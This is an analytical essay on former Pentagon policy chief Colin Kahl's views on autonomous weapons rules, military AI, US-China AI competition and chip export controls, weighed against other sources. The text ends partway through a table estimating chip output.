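# Colin Kahl on AI, national security and US-China competition

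## Kahl's career and his view of human judgment in war

Colin Kahl is an American political scientist and former defense official who directs the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies at Stanford University. From April 2021 to July 2023 he was US Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the civilian who runs the Pentagon's strategy and policy staff. He began his career as a security scholar, and his first book examined how scarce resources and population pressure contribute to civil wars. Under President Barack Obama he ran Middle East policy at the Pentagon and later served as national security adviser to Vice President Joe Biden. He joined Stanford between government jobs and returned after leaving the Pentagon. He also advises RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military.

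Kahl's published views on AI come mainly from these works:

- *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*, in Foreign Affairs (early 2025), which urged the incoming Trump administration to build on Biden's policies.
- *The Real AI Race*, also in Foreign Affairs (July 2025), written with Jim Mitre of RAND.
- An interview with Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank: Chivvis and Kahl (2025), *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (November 2025).
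- *The Myth of the AI Race*, again in Foreign Affairs (January 2026).
- An episode of World Class, the podcast he hosts: the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (summer 2026). His guests were Sasha Baker of OpenAI and Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, both former colleagues from the Biden administration.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the Carnegie interview, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that is as smart as the smartest humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The first essay used a slightly lower standard, "equaling or surpassing humans." Compute means the chips and data centers that companies use to train and run AI models.

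Frontier models are mostly irrelevant to autonomous weapons. A drone that steers itself into a tank needs image-recognition software, which can be quite simple. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn treat weapon autonomy and frontier AI safety as separate problems in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026). They think the useful question about a weapon is how autonomous it is.

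### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rules on such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. Kahl told Chivvis that his office drafted the directive, and the text partly supports him. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists the policy under secretary's office as its originator, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved it. Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, led the rewrite. But the central sentence dates from the first version, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Paul Scharre led the group that wrote that version. His *Noteworthy* (2023), an annotated edition of the new text, treats the 2023 revision as the first major update since then, though Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was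 "not a major policy change."

The directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Designers must build both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

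The Pentagon is also required to test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Operators need an interface they can understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The people who authorize or operate the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

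Autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the military fields the weapon, the same officials must agree again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. Kahl therefore had a say at both stages while he was under secretary for policy. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment restarts the process.

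The senior review has many exceptions. It isn't required for semi-autonomous weapons, for human-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at incoming missiles or other equipment, or for non-lethal systems, such as jammers, that target objects. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons or mines at all. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

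Kahl's summary is stricter than the directive's text. In the interview he said the directive requires "meaningful degrees of human oversight and judgment" at all times. The directive governs how the military designs, approves and uses a weapon, but it does not require continuous oversight of one already in flight. "Meaningful" is also a contested word, because campaigners for a treaty have long called for "meaningful human control," a phrase that US governments have resisted. The directive's word, "appropriate," is deliberately flexible. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US explained that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the kind of fighting, and that judgment need not mean manual control.

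The directive also does not contain a "human in the loop" rule. In military usage, a human in the loop approves each attack, and a human on the loop watches and can intervene. The Pentagon may build a weapon with neither if the weapon passes review. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the wording recognizes the value of human judgment, but criticized the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous 2012 phrase instead of clarifying it. Kahl does not claim that the policy is stricter than this when he goes into detail. He told Chivvis that people often misread it as requiring a human to control the drone the entire way.

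As of early December, it is unclear whether the 2023 text still stands or a new version has taken effect. On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported the resulting early September deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June to warn against a revision that would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. A 2026 U.S. Senate bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add a duty to "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon in use.

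A written rule also works only if the Pentagon follows it. A congressional watchdog report from October 2026 surveyed Pentagon AI projects, including weapons designed to recognize targets. Officials admitted that such projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

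### The HARM missile and the test of trust

Kahl explained his idea of human judgment most clearly with an example he gave Chivvis. The HARM is an American missile that homes in on signals from enemy air-defense radars. In the simple case, a pilot detects a radar, locks the missile onto it and fires, so a human has chosen the target. In the second case, the pilot fires before any radar is on. The missile loiters until something else, such as a decoy, provokes the enemy into switching on a radar, and then homes in on it. No human chose that particular radar, but the US military has long had this option.

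"Loiters" is imprecise, because a HARM flies for minutes and cannot circle. In its pre-briefed mode, the crew sends it toward a place where they expect a radar, and it homes in if one starts transmitting. Israel's Harpy drone, which circles and waits, would suit the argument better. The difference matters under the directive, whose glossary counts missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, as long as the crew's tactics make it likely that only the intended targets are in view when the seeker turns on. A HARM shot at a known site can meet that condition. A drone that searches a large area for hours is less likely to meet it, because the operator knows much less about what it will find.

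Chivvis objected that the existence of such weapons does not show that anyone should build more of them. Kahl conceded that "the fact that we've done it before, doesn't mean we should do it again." He said he accepts the HARM because the military has a lot of confidence in its sensor. He then treated a drone's computer vision as another sensor and judged it the same way, by how much trust there is that the system will act as its users intend, in a way they can accept morally, legally and in its consequences. If there is a high degree of trust, he said, "then it's just a weapon."

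A little earlier, he had said that humans should make the decision to use force "in all cases," be confident that the attack will match their objectives and comply with domestic law and the laws of armed conflict, and be accountable for it. His later, shorter version of these conditions leaves out accountability. The two are probably best read together, as a test of reliability, lawfulness and responsibility.

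The test does, however, move the human decision from a particular target to a category of targets. With the pre-fired HARM, a person still decides to use force, but against whatever radar switches on in some area during some period. How comfortable one should be with that depends on how well the sensor can distinguish members of the category from everything else, and here the step from radar seeker to camera is bigger than Kahl allows. A radar seeker detects an air-defense radar by its transmissions, and few civilian objects resemble such a radar, whereas a camera has to distinguish soldiers from farmers.

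Ray Ramos (2026) argues for this distinction from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*. He led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorized fire on the wrong location after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to it. Two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped him that day, but he still wants people to make the lethal decision. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. On a city street, a figure in a window may be hanging laundry or aiming a rifle, and he thinks telling which takes judgment that more data will not supply. That last claim is open to doubt, since software keeps getting better at reading scenes and his own story is one of human error, but his distinction between environments still holds. It is also compatible with Kahl's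 test, under which the same drone might deserve trust over water and none in a town. But Kahl gives no error rate or standard of proof, so whoever does the testing would largely have to decide how reliable a weapon must be.

In November 2025 Kahl described Ukraine's drones as semi-autonomous and said full autonomy might come "eventually," but it had already come at least once. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, reports that a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut two years earlier, after AI had identified the targets. He adds that such machines killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. In early December the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the Red Cross committee's law blog, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would not cover Kahl's anti-radar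 missile. Binding rules looked unlikely, though. Olivia Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the two countries were set to oppose opening negotiations at a meeting in Geneva.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The question of trust became a contract dispute in 2026. On January 9 Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March the Pentagon took what the association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defense, but that frontier AI is "simply not reliable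 enough" for them today, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the same report.

Under Kahl's test, Amodei's refusal amounts to saying that the technology is not yet reliable enough. "Any lawful use" covers only the legal part of the test and leaves reliability to the Pentagon's own reviewers. This comparison is an inference from an interview Kahl gave seven weeks before Hegseth's order, not his verdict on the dispute. In the interview, he did worry about the institutions his test relies on. He praised the Trump administration for adopting military AI faster, but called speed "especially reckless" without ethical and legal guardrails. He also agreed with Chivvis that the government was firing people it needed, naming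 military lawyers and inspectors general.

### AI that advises commanders

Much military AI has no role in firing weapons. Kahl explained its uses to Chivvis with the OODA loop, Pentagon shorthand for observe, orient, decide, act. AI helps the military observe by processing images from drones and satellites. He thinks it matters most in the orient step, where software finds patterns in more data than people could read. His example is Maven, a Palantir system that the United States has used in the Middle East and to help Ukraine follow the battlefield. In the decide step, AI can recommend targets, weapons and forces. Kahl could also imagine an AI adviser that proposes whole courses of action to a commander, alongside the advice of intelligence and legal staff, though he said in November 2025 that the military was not close to this.

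By the summer of 2026, Kahl was citing reports that Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven in current US conflicts. In that podcast he recalled that Hicks used to describe the aim as "decision advantage." Baker, his guest from OpenAI, wanted AI to help people make better decisions faster, with humans still exercising judgment over the use of force. Chhabra added that adversaries are easier to deter when they know the US military can see more and act sooner.

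Speed and judgment can conflict. An officer who gets hundreds of recommended targets a day may approve each one but exercise little judgment over any of them. Directive 3000.09 does little about this because it covers weapon systems but not planning software. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, an analyst at the Hudson Institute called this a "big change."

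### Nuclear weapons and the Political Declaration

The Biden administration did adopt a human-in-the-loop rule for nuclear weapons in the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, which the Pentagon published while Kahl was policy chief. The review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge beyond the launch order to the information behind it. However, the pledge does not keep AI out of early-warning systems, and a later president can drop it. In 2024 Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower statement about human control of nuclear decisions. In 2026 a US Senate committee approved language that would ban AI launch decisions by law.

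The State Department, rather than Kahl, deserves credit for the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. American diplomats launched it in The Hague in February 2023 and published a revised text that November, after he had left office. Endorsing states promise to use military AI in line with international law, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train personnel, test systems, and keep the ability to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways. By the end of 2024, more than fifty states had endorsed it, most of them US allies and partners, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not binding, provides for no inspections and bans no weapons. The February draft included a clause on human control over nuclear weapons, which the diplomats cut from the November text.

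### Jamming, drones and Taiwan

Kahl expects weapons to become more autonomous mainly because of jamming. In Ukraine, a pilot steers a small drone toward its target by video. If a jammer cuts the link, software on board recognizes the target and guides the drone the rest of the way. The next step is a drone that chooses what to hit and when, within limits set by a human. Kahl said that everybody would prefer to keep humans in or on the loop, but that this will often be impossible against an enemy who can block GPS and disable satellites. The Senate bill's duty to "consistently monitor" would be hard to meet for the same reason if courts and commanders took it literally.

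Chivvis asked whether the world's most powerful military could not set its own terms. Kahl mostly answered with the directive and the HARM. He did not discuss a partial alternative, the drones that both armies in Ukraine fly on a trailing fiber-optic cable. Jammers cannot block signals sent through the cable, so the pilot stays in control to the end. But the cable limits the range to tens of kilometers at most, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. Kahl's argument is therefore stronger there than in Ukraine, the battlefield he takes it from.

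Kahl also told Chivvis that drones and AI decision tools have been "overwhelmingly defense dominant" in Ukraine, because they make it very hard for either side, and for Russia above all, to take ground. He wants the same effect in the Taiwan Strait, so that China concludes it cannot land an army and does not try. He therefore backs two Pentagon plans, Replicator and Hellscape. Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023, a month after Kahl left, to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous systems within two years. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Frank Bajak, 2023) reported that the plan faced immense technological and personnel challenges. Hellscape is US Indo-Pacific Command's idea to fill the strait with unmanned craft at the start of an invasion and buy time for other forces to arrive.

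Hegseth has since gone further, proposing an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. A November 30 memo set October 1, 2027 as the date for its first operations, according to Brandi Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. As a new unified command, it needs approval from Congress, which it did not yet have.

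The sea war in Ukraine supports Kahl's comparison with Taiwan. With almost no navy left, Ukraine used sea drones and missiles to drive Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. Ships crossing open water are also the kind of target for which Ramos thinks autonomy might work. But the land front Kahl has in mind is static for reasons besides drones, including minefields, artillery and the failure of either side to control the air. Most of the small drones used to defend it could not cross the strait, and larger ones cost more. Ukraine gets its supplies by road and rail from friendly neighbors, whereas Taiwan would have to fight largely with what was already on the island. China could also impose a blockade instead of landing, and drones massed against an invasion fleet would be less useful for breaking it.

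Kahl is less sure about AI's overall effect on deterrence than about the plans. He said he could argue either way about whether AI makes a failure of deterrence over Taiwan more likely. Manufacturing is a problem for his case. A defense made of tens of thousands of expendable drones favors whoever can replace them fastest, and turning AI into physical goods is the area where Kahl himself expects China to beat the United States.

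## The five AI races and why Kahl expects no single winner

Kahl's worry about American manufacturing is part of a wider argument that the United States can lead in the best-known part of AI and still lose ground in the rest. It starts with what winning would mean. In the Carnegie interview, Chivvis and Kahl agreed that competition with China has no end point. Kahl said that people in Washington agree on competing with China but not on the result they want. Some hawks, including his friend Matt Pottinger, want to contain China until its system collapses, as the Soviet Union's did. Kahl thinks this is infeasible and probably reckless, because it could lead to war. He says China is "not going anywhere" and wants the United States to stay in control of its own security, prosperity and way of life alongside it.

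### The five races

Kahl and Mitre count at least five contests between the United States and China in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, their open summary of *The Real AI Race*.

The race to innovate is the race to AGI, and the leader is whoever has the most capable models. Kahl and Mitre thought American labs had a narrow lead, partly because of export controls on chips. They thought this lead was fragile, since China was only months behind and Washington was turning away from federal research funding. They want the government to track progress in Silicon Valley and China, help labs get computing power, energy and talent, and protect the labs from spies.

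The second race is to get AI into the military and intelligence agencies. Kahl and Mitre don't name an outright leader here, but they think China has a structural advantage because it requires civilian companies and the military to share technology. American agencies got new models late, bought slowly and resisted change. The proposed remedy is a standing partnership in which the government and AI companies develop applications together.

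A country leads the economic race if its companies use AI widely to raise productivity and its workers can cope with the disruption. Kahl and Mitre put the United States ahead in software and China ahead in physical industries. Kahl calls the physical part "turning bits into atoms," because if AI discovers a drug, someone still has to make it. He also thinks Beijing is more comfortable with replacing workers because China's population is aging. He and Mitre propose tax credits and grants for AI and robotics in manufacturing, logistics and energy, plus retraining and better unemployment benefits.

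The fourth race is over whose AI stack other countries use. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said the United States would win if 80 percent of the world ran on American technology, and Kahl accepted that measure in a lecture at Stanford in mid-2026. Kahl and Mitre did not say who was ahead. They warned that American companies were neglecting poorer countries, where China was offering subsidized infrastructure and "good enough" AI. They want those countries to have government-backed finance for digital infrastructure and access to American cloud computing.

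The fifth is the race to the bottom, in which rivals cut corners on safety, and both countries should avoid it.

Kahl said in the lecture that the exact number of races matters little. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts three in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026). Jackson keeps all five in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) but scores them differently. He argues that a country's gains from AI are what remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption, so a country that handles these well could overtake one that reached AGI first. Kahl and Mitre treat safety mostly as a matter of dangers that both sides share, while Jackson also sees it as a way to do better in the other four races.

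### Robots and adoption

Kahl's main evidence on the economy is the number of industrial robots each country installs. He told Chivvis that China installed 300,000 in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, and the United States "something like 35,000." Both figures are right, allowing for rounding. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) gives 295,000 for China, or 54 percent of world demand, and its *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) gives 34,164 for the United States, down 9 percent from the year before. China's lead is proportionally smaller in robots already at work, at about 2,027,000 to 393,700, which is the ratio in the title of the federation's American release, *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025).

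These figures measure automation, not AI. Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed, and China has far more factories to put them in. But China's large stock of robots, and its many companies that know how to build and install them, give it a better starting point for putting AI into machines.

China's lead in AI adoption is solid in factories but less clear in office work. In the lecture, Kahl cited a measure that put AI adoption by companies considerably higher in China than in the US. But he expected American adoption to be much higher within a year, because many businesses had embraced AI coding tools released around the start of 2026. Chorzempa also doubts that China is as far ahead in adoption as many people assume.

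### The size of the model gap

In November 2025 Kahl said Chinese labs were "probably six months" behind the leading American ones, and that a year or two earlier he would have said one or two years. By mid-2026 he estimated six to nine months, based on tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April and found it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026).

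Testers get such a number by finding the older American model that a new Chinese one matches, then counting the months between the two releases. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute did this with 70 tests of narrow hacking skills. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed most like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. Overall, the institute found that recent open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

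On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and some observers thought the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding in a ranking by the evaluator Arena. A week later, CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart published preliminary results showing K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a second test, on flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, the best American models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. Arena's rankings depend largely on which answers people prefer. The government tests are a better guide to a strategic lead, although they cover only hacking.

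Later estimates mostly stay within Kahl's range. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), put China six to eight months behind at the end of July. In October, Biden's former national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, put the gap at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). That same month, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This need not contradict the estimates in months, because a few points on a benchmark can take months of work. In late November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the gap could reach nine months as Chinese labs face pressure from export controls and a crackdown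 on distillation.

Kahl's estimate of "months, not years" still held a year later, but measuring the gap in months can mislead. If AI improves faster, the same six-month gap means a bigger difference in ability. The estimates also compare released models, and labs sometimes hold their best ones back, as Anthropic did with Mythos in the spring of 2026 because of its hacking ability. Kahl used Mythos in the lecture to argue that a short lead is worth having, because banks and power companies could use those months to fix their software before an opponent had a similar tool.

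### Nigeria and the market

Chivvis asked Kahl why it matters to the United States whether Nigeria builds on American or Chinese AI. Kahl began with population, saying that if trends continued in a straight line, Nigeria would have 800 million people in 2100 and China 700 million, though he doubted this would happen. The United Nations' 2024 projections support his doubt, putting Nigeria below 500 million and China above 600 million. His broader point, that Africa will matter much more as its population grows, does not depend on Nigeria overtaking China.

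Kahl said the market will leave gaps. American companies invest in places with money and energy, such as the Gulf states, and in places with a very large population or an important part of the AI supply chain. The poorest countries have few customers who can pay, and a data center there may first need roads, fiber-optic cable and a power supply. Kahl wanted two US government lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, to support projects that companies would not fund alone. He liked the Trump administration's plan to sell American AI abroad as a complete package, but wanted it fully funded and aimed at these countries.

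Nigeria, which Chivvis picked, is a poor example for this argument because Kahl later listed it among the populous countries where he had "no doubt" that companies would invest massively. A small, poor country such as Malawi would make his case better.

Kahl calls China's alternative "AI in a box." Chinese companies offer models and chips that are good enough, build the data centers quickly, and add ports, phone networks and power plants if a country lacks them. Beijing subsidizes the work for geopolitical reasons. Kahl said in the lecture that the main obstacle is that China does not have enough good chips to fill data centers around the world. If China fills them with American chips, he does not count the result as an American stack.

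Chinese models can also spread without Chinese data centers, because many are free to download. In the lecture, Kahl showed figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. DeepSeek ranked first, Anthropic second, and three of the top five companies were Chinese. OpenRouter probably overstates China's share of the whole market, since large businesses often buy directly from American providers. In February 2026, Cohen wrote in *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the U.S. and China* that cheap, open Chinese models attract the Global South, but that American companies still lead in making money from AI.

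By late 2026 China had many more suppliers of such models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, compares three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. But the newest Chinese models are harder to run independently. McGuire noted that K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and that almost all the cloud chips that can run it come from US firms. K3 is also not especially cheap. Axios put its cost 40 percent below that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but McGuire found that Moonshot charges more for it than Anthropic and OpenAI charge for some versions of their flagship models.

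### A defense of democracy

Kahl told Chivvis that he sees American AI as "a defense-of-democracy tool," though he does not expect it to make countries democratic. His argument is mostly about what Chinese AI would do. Chinese models evade questions about Tiananmen Square or the Uyghurs, or give the Communist Party's answer. A student who asks one about the South China Sea may never learn that an international tribunal rejected China's claims in 2016. Kahl also fears surveillance, because Chinese "safe city" systems combine facial recognition with other data and may send some of it to Beijing.

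The censorship is real, but Kahl's test of it is weak. He had his master's students run policy memos through one American and one Chinese model and ask how China would respond. The answers were very different, but two American models might also disagree. The surveillance worry applies more to cloud services and city cameras than to open models. Kahl acknowledged in the lecture that a university running a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't have to send anything to Beijing. The university can also retrain the model to remove some of the censorship.

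Chivvis objected that giving America's best AI to an authoritarian state might strengthen that state. Kahl agreed that it could, because autocracies often depend on performance for their legitimacy, and one that delivers better services may last longer. He added that American tools could serve propaganda and surveillance if companies did not enforce their terms of service. He said he worries most about those uses, and less about AI making a government more efficient.

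That is more a concession than a rebuttal. It matters in practice because the market he describes favors the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. *The Real AI Race*, published by Foreign Affairs, opens with Sacks citing the need to win to justify chip exports to both countries. For American AI to defend democracy there, companies would have to refuse some requests from governments that are very large customers.

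### From primacy to bipolarity

Over about a year, Kahl's three essays moved from describing an American lead to describing a divided field. The first, in Foreign Affairs, was subtitled "To Stay Ahead of China, Trump Must Build on Biden's Work," which implies that the United States leads and could keep its lead. In July 2025 he and Mitre still wrote about how to win, but they thought America's position in the other four races was "far more precarious" than at the frontier. *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, is subtitled "Neither America Nor China Can Achieve True Tech Dominance." Editors often write titles, so these may exaggerate the shift, but the text changed too. In the 2026 essay, Kahl called an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" the most plausible outcome, and thought that Trump's December decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China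 had made it more likely.

The argument has three premises:

1. AI competition takes place in separate domains: the best models, the compute to train and run them, the technology and standards that other countries use, and AI in physical things such as robots, factories and weapons.
2. A lead in one domain "does not automatically translate" into a lead in another.
3. The United States and China are strong in different domains.

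If all three hold, each country can lead in some parts of AI without either winning overall.

The third premise has good support. Kahl says the United States leads in models and, by a wider margin, in compute, while China leads in the robot figures. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that the four main American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend just over $53 billion over three years, a sign of the two countries' different priorities.

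The first two premises are shakier. Kahl's own account of the chip shortage links the domains, since a lack of compute limits how many data centers China can build abroad. He also told Chivvis that the countries best at using AI will be better at developing drugs, missiles and ships, so a lead in AI can become a lead elsewhere. The word "automatically" keeps these examples from refuting the premise, but it also makes the premise too weak to show that bipolarity is the likeliest outcome. That would require leads to carry over slowly or only in part.

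### If AI improves AI

The biggest threat to the second premise is AI that does AI research. American labs already use their models to write much of the code for the next ones. If the models took over all of the research, each generation could speed up the next, and a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. Kahl said in the mid-2026 lecture that if this feedback loop works and depends on large amounts of compute, there may be a threshold beyond which the first mover has a profound advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that many US policy circles under Biden came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance.

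Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that the advantage would last. They argue that a lasting advantage would require exponential growth, but technologies usually meet diminishing returns. Each further gain in a model's performance has so far required multiplying the compute used. They expect progress to be limited by hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, where China may have advantages. They also expect competitors to catch up once the competitors' own systems begin improving themselves. AI methods spread fast. For example, DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

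Their case is stronger on electricity than on hardware. If compute is the limit, the loop benefits the country with far more of it, which for now is the United States. Copying would also get harder if a lab used its best model only internally, because competitors need to query a model to distill it.

A large lead in models would still have to be turned into a lead in other domains. A brilliant AI engineer could design a better robot, but someone would have to build the factory, get the parts and connect the power, and China does these things faster. Software and hacking don't have this delay, so a lead in models would carry over to them first. Kahl's second premise therefore looks sound for manufacturing over the next several years and much less sound for cyberspace. The premise could fail for manufacturing too if AI learns to plan and run factories as well as it writes code, and Kahl's forecast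 of bipolarity depends on that not happening soon.

### Whether there is a race

Arbel and Tokson go further than Kahl and reject the idea of an AI race. They say that AI has no finish line, that competitors soon copy any lead, and that customers switch easily between models. Kahl would accept much of this, but they differ from him over the effect of race talk. They think it is self-fulfilling because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response, while safety rules start to look like a handicap. Arbel and Tokson want the United States to compete by offering safer and more reliable AI, and to regulate it by weighing costs and benefits, as it does with other technologies.

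*Transformer* looks at who gains from the story of a US-China AI race. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. The article also lists RAND, where Mitre works and which Kahl advises, among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China and AI. *Transformer* discloses that its main funder also funded RAND.

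Kahl replies that the race is "baked in" to the US-China rivalry and to competition among rich companies, so dropping the word would not stop it. In the lecture he called the term inaccurate and in some ways counterproductive, but inevitable. He also distrusts some of the industry's claims. When Chivvis brought up a warning by Nvidia's chief executive that regulation would make America lose the race, Kahl said it was "ridiculous" to suggest that China's Huawei was close behind Nvidia in chips.

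He is probably right about the companies, which would race each other even if China had no AI industry. His reply is weaker for governments, because their beliefs about each other help create the rivalry. *Transformer* found that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. In its latest five-year plan, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI, although the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build it. This evidence supports Kahl's case for bipolarity, because it suggests Beijing is deliberately putting its effort into other parts of AI. It also suggests that the race to AGI, the first of his five, may be mainly between American companies.

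## The case for controlling chip exports to China

Kahl thinks America's lead over China is widest in compute, and that export controls help preserve it. These US rules ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a license to sell them. He says they restrict China's access to the machines that make advanced chips, the finished chips, and a special kind of memory, all of which it needs for AI.

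### What the controls deny China

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light, and finer circuits let a chip do more work for the same electricity. The finest circuits are printed with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Kahl told Chivvis that China lacks these machines and so "cannot produce chips below seven nanometers," an industry label in which smaller numbers mean newer generations. He said the export control on the machines began under Trump, continued under Biden and is still in place. According to the Financial Times (2024), Trump worked with the Dutch government to ban the sales, and Biden expanded the restrictions. "Cannot" is slightly too strong, because a factory can make finer circuits with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, though this is slow and spoils more chips. The ban mainly limits how many good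 chips China can make and raises their cost.

China could get around this by buying the chips instead, until October 2022, when the Biden administration barred sales to China of AI chips above certain performance limits.

The last control covers high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Without enough of this memory, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Kahl compared the memory to how much a model can hold in its head at once. He said the Biden administration restricted the advanced versions "on the way out the door" and that Trump has kept the restriction. The restriction affects Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, even if Huawei's processors are decent.

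### Kahl's numbers

In November 2025 Kahl said that about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI compute was in the United States or run by American cloud companies, and about 15 percent was China's, a ratio of 5 to 1. Two months later, in *The Myth of the AI Race*, he estimated that American firms controlled roughly 70 percent and Chinese firms roughly 10 percent, a ratio of 7 to 1. The higher ratio doesn't show that the American lead grew. The two definitions differ a little, and the ratio depends heavily on China's share, which is hard to measure because smuggled chips go unreported.

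Kahl's figures for chip production imply a much bigger gap. He told Chivvis that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910, is 60 to 70 percent as good as Nvidia's 2022 H100, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips are two to four times better than the H100. By those estimates, one Blackwell is worth about three to seven Ascend 910s. He said Huawei would make "several hundred thousand" Ascend 910s in 2025, while Nvidia would ship 7 million chips, including "millions" of Blackwells.

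The table below combines these figures into an illustrative estimate. The exact number of Huawei chips and the split between Blackwells and other Nvidia chips are assumptions that fit Kahl's wording. The estimate counts each non-Blackwell Nvidia chip as one H100.

| Output in 2025 | Smallest gap | Middle case | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 800,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
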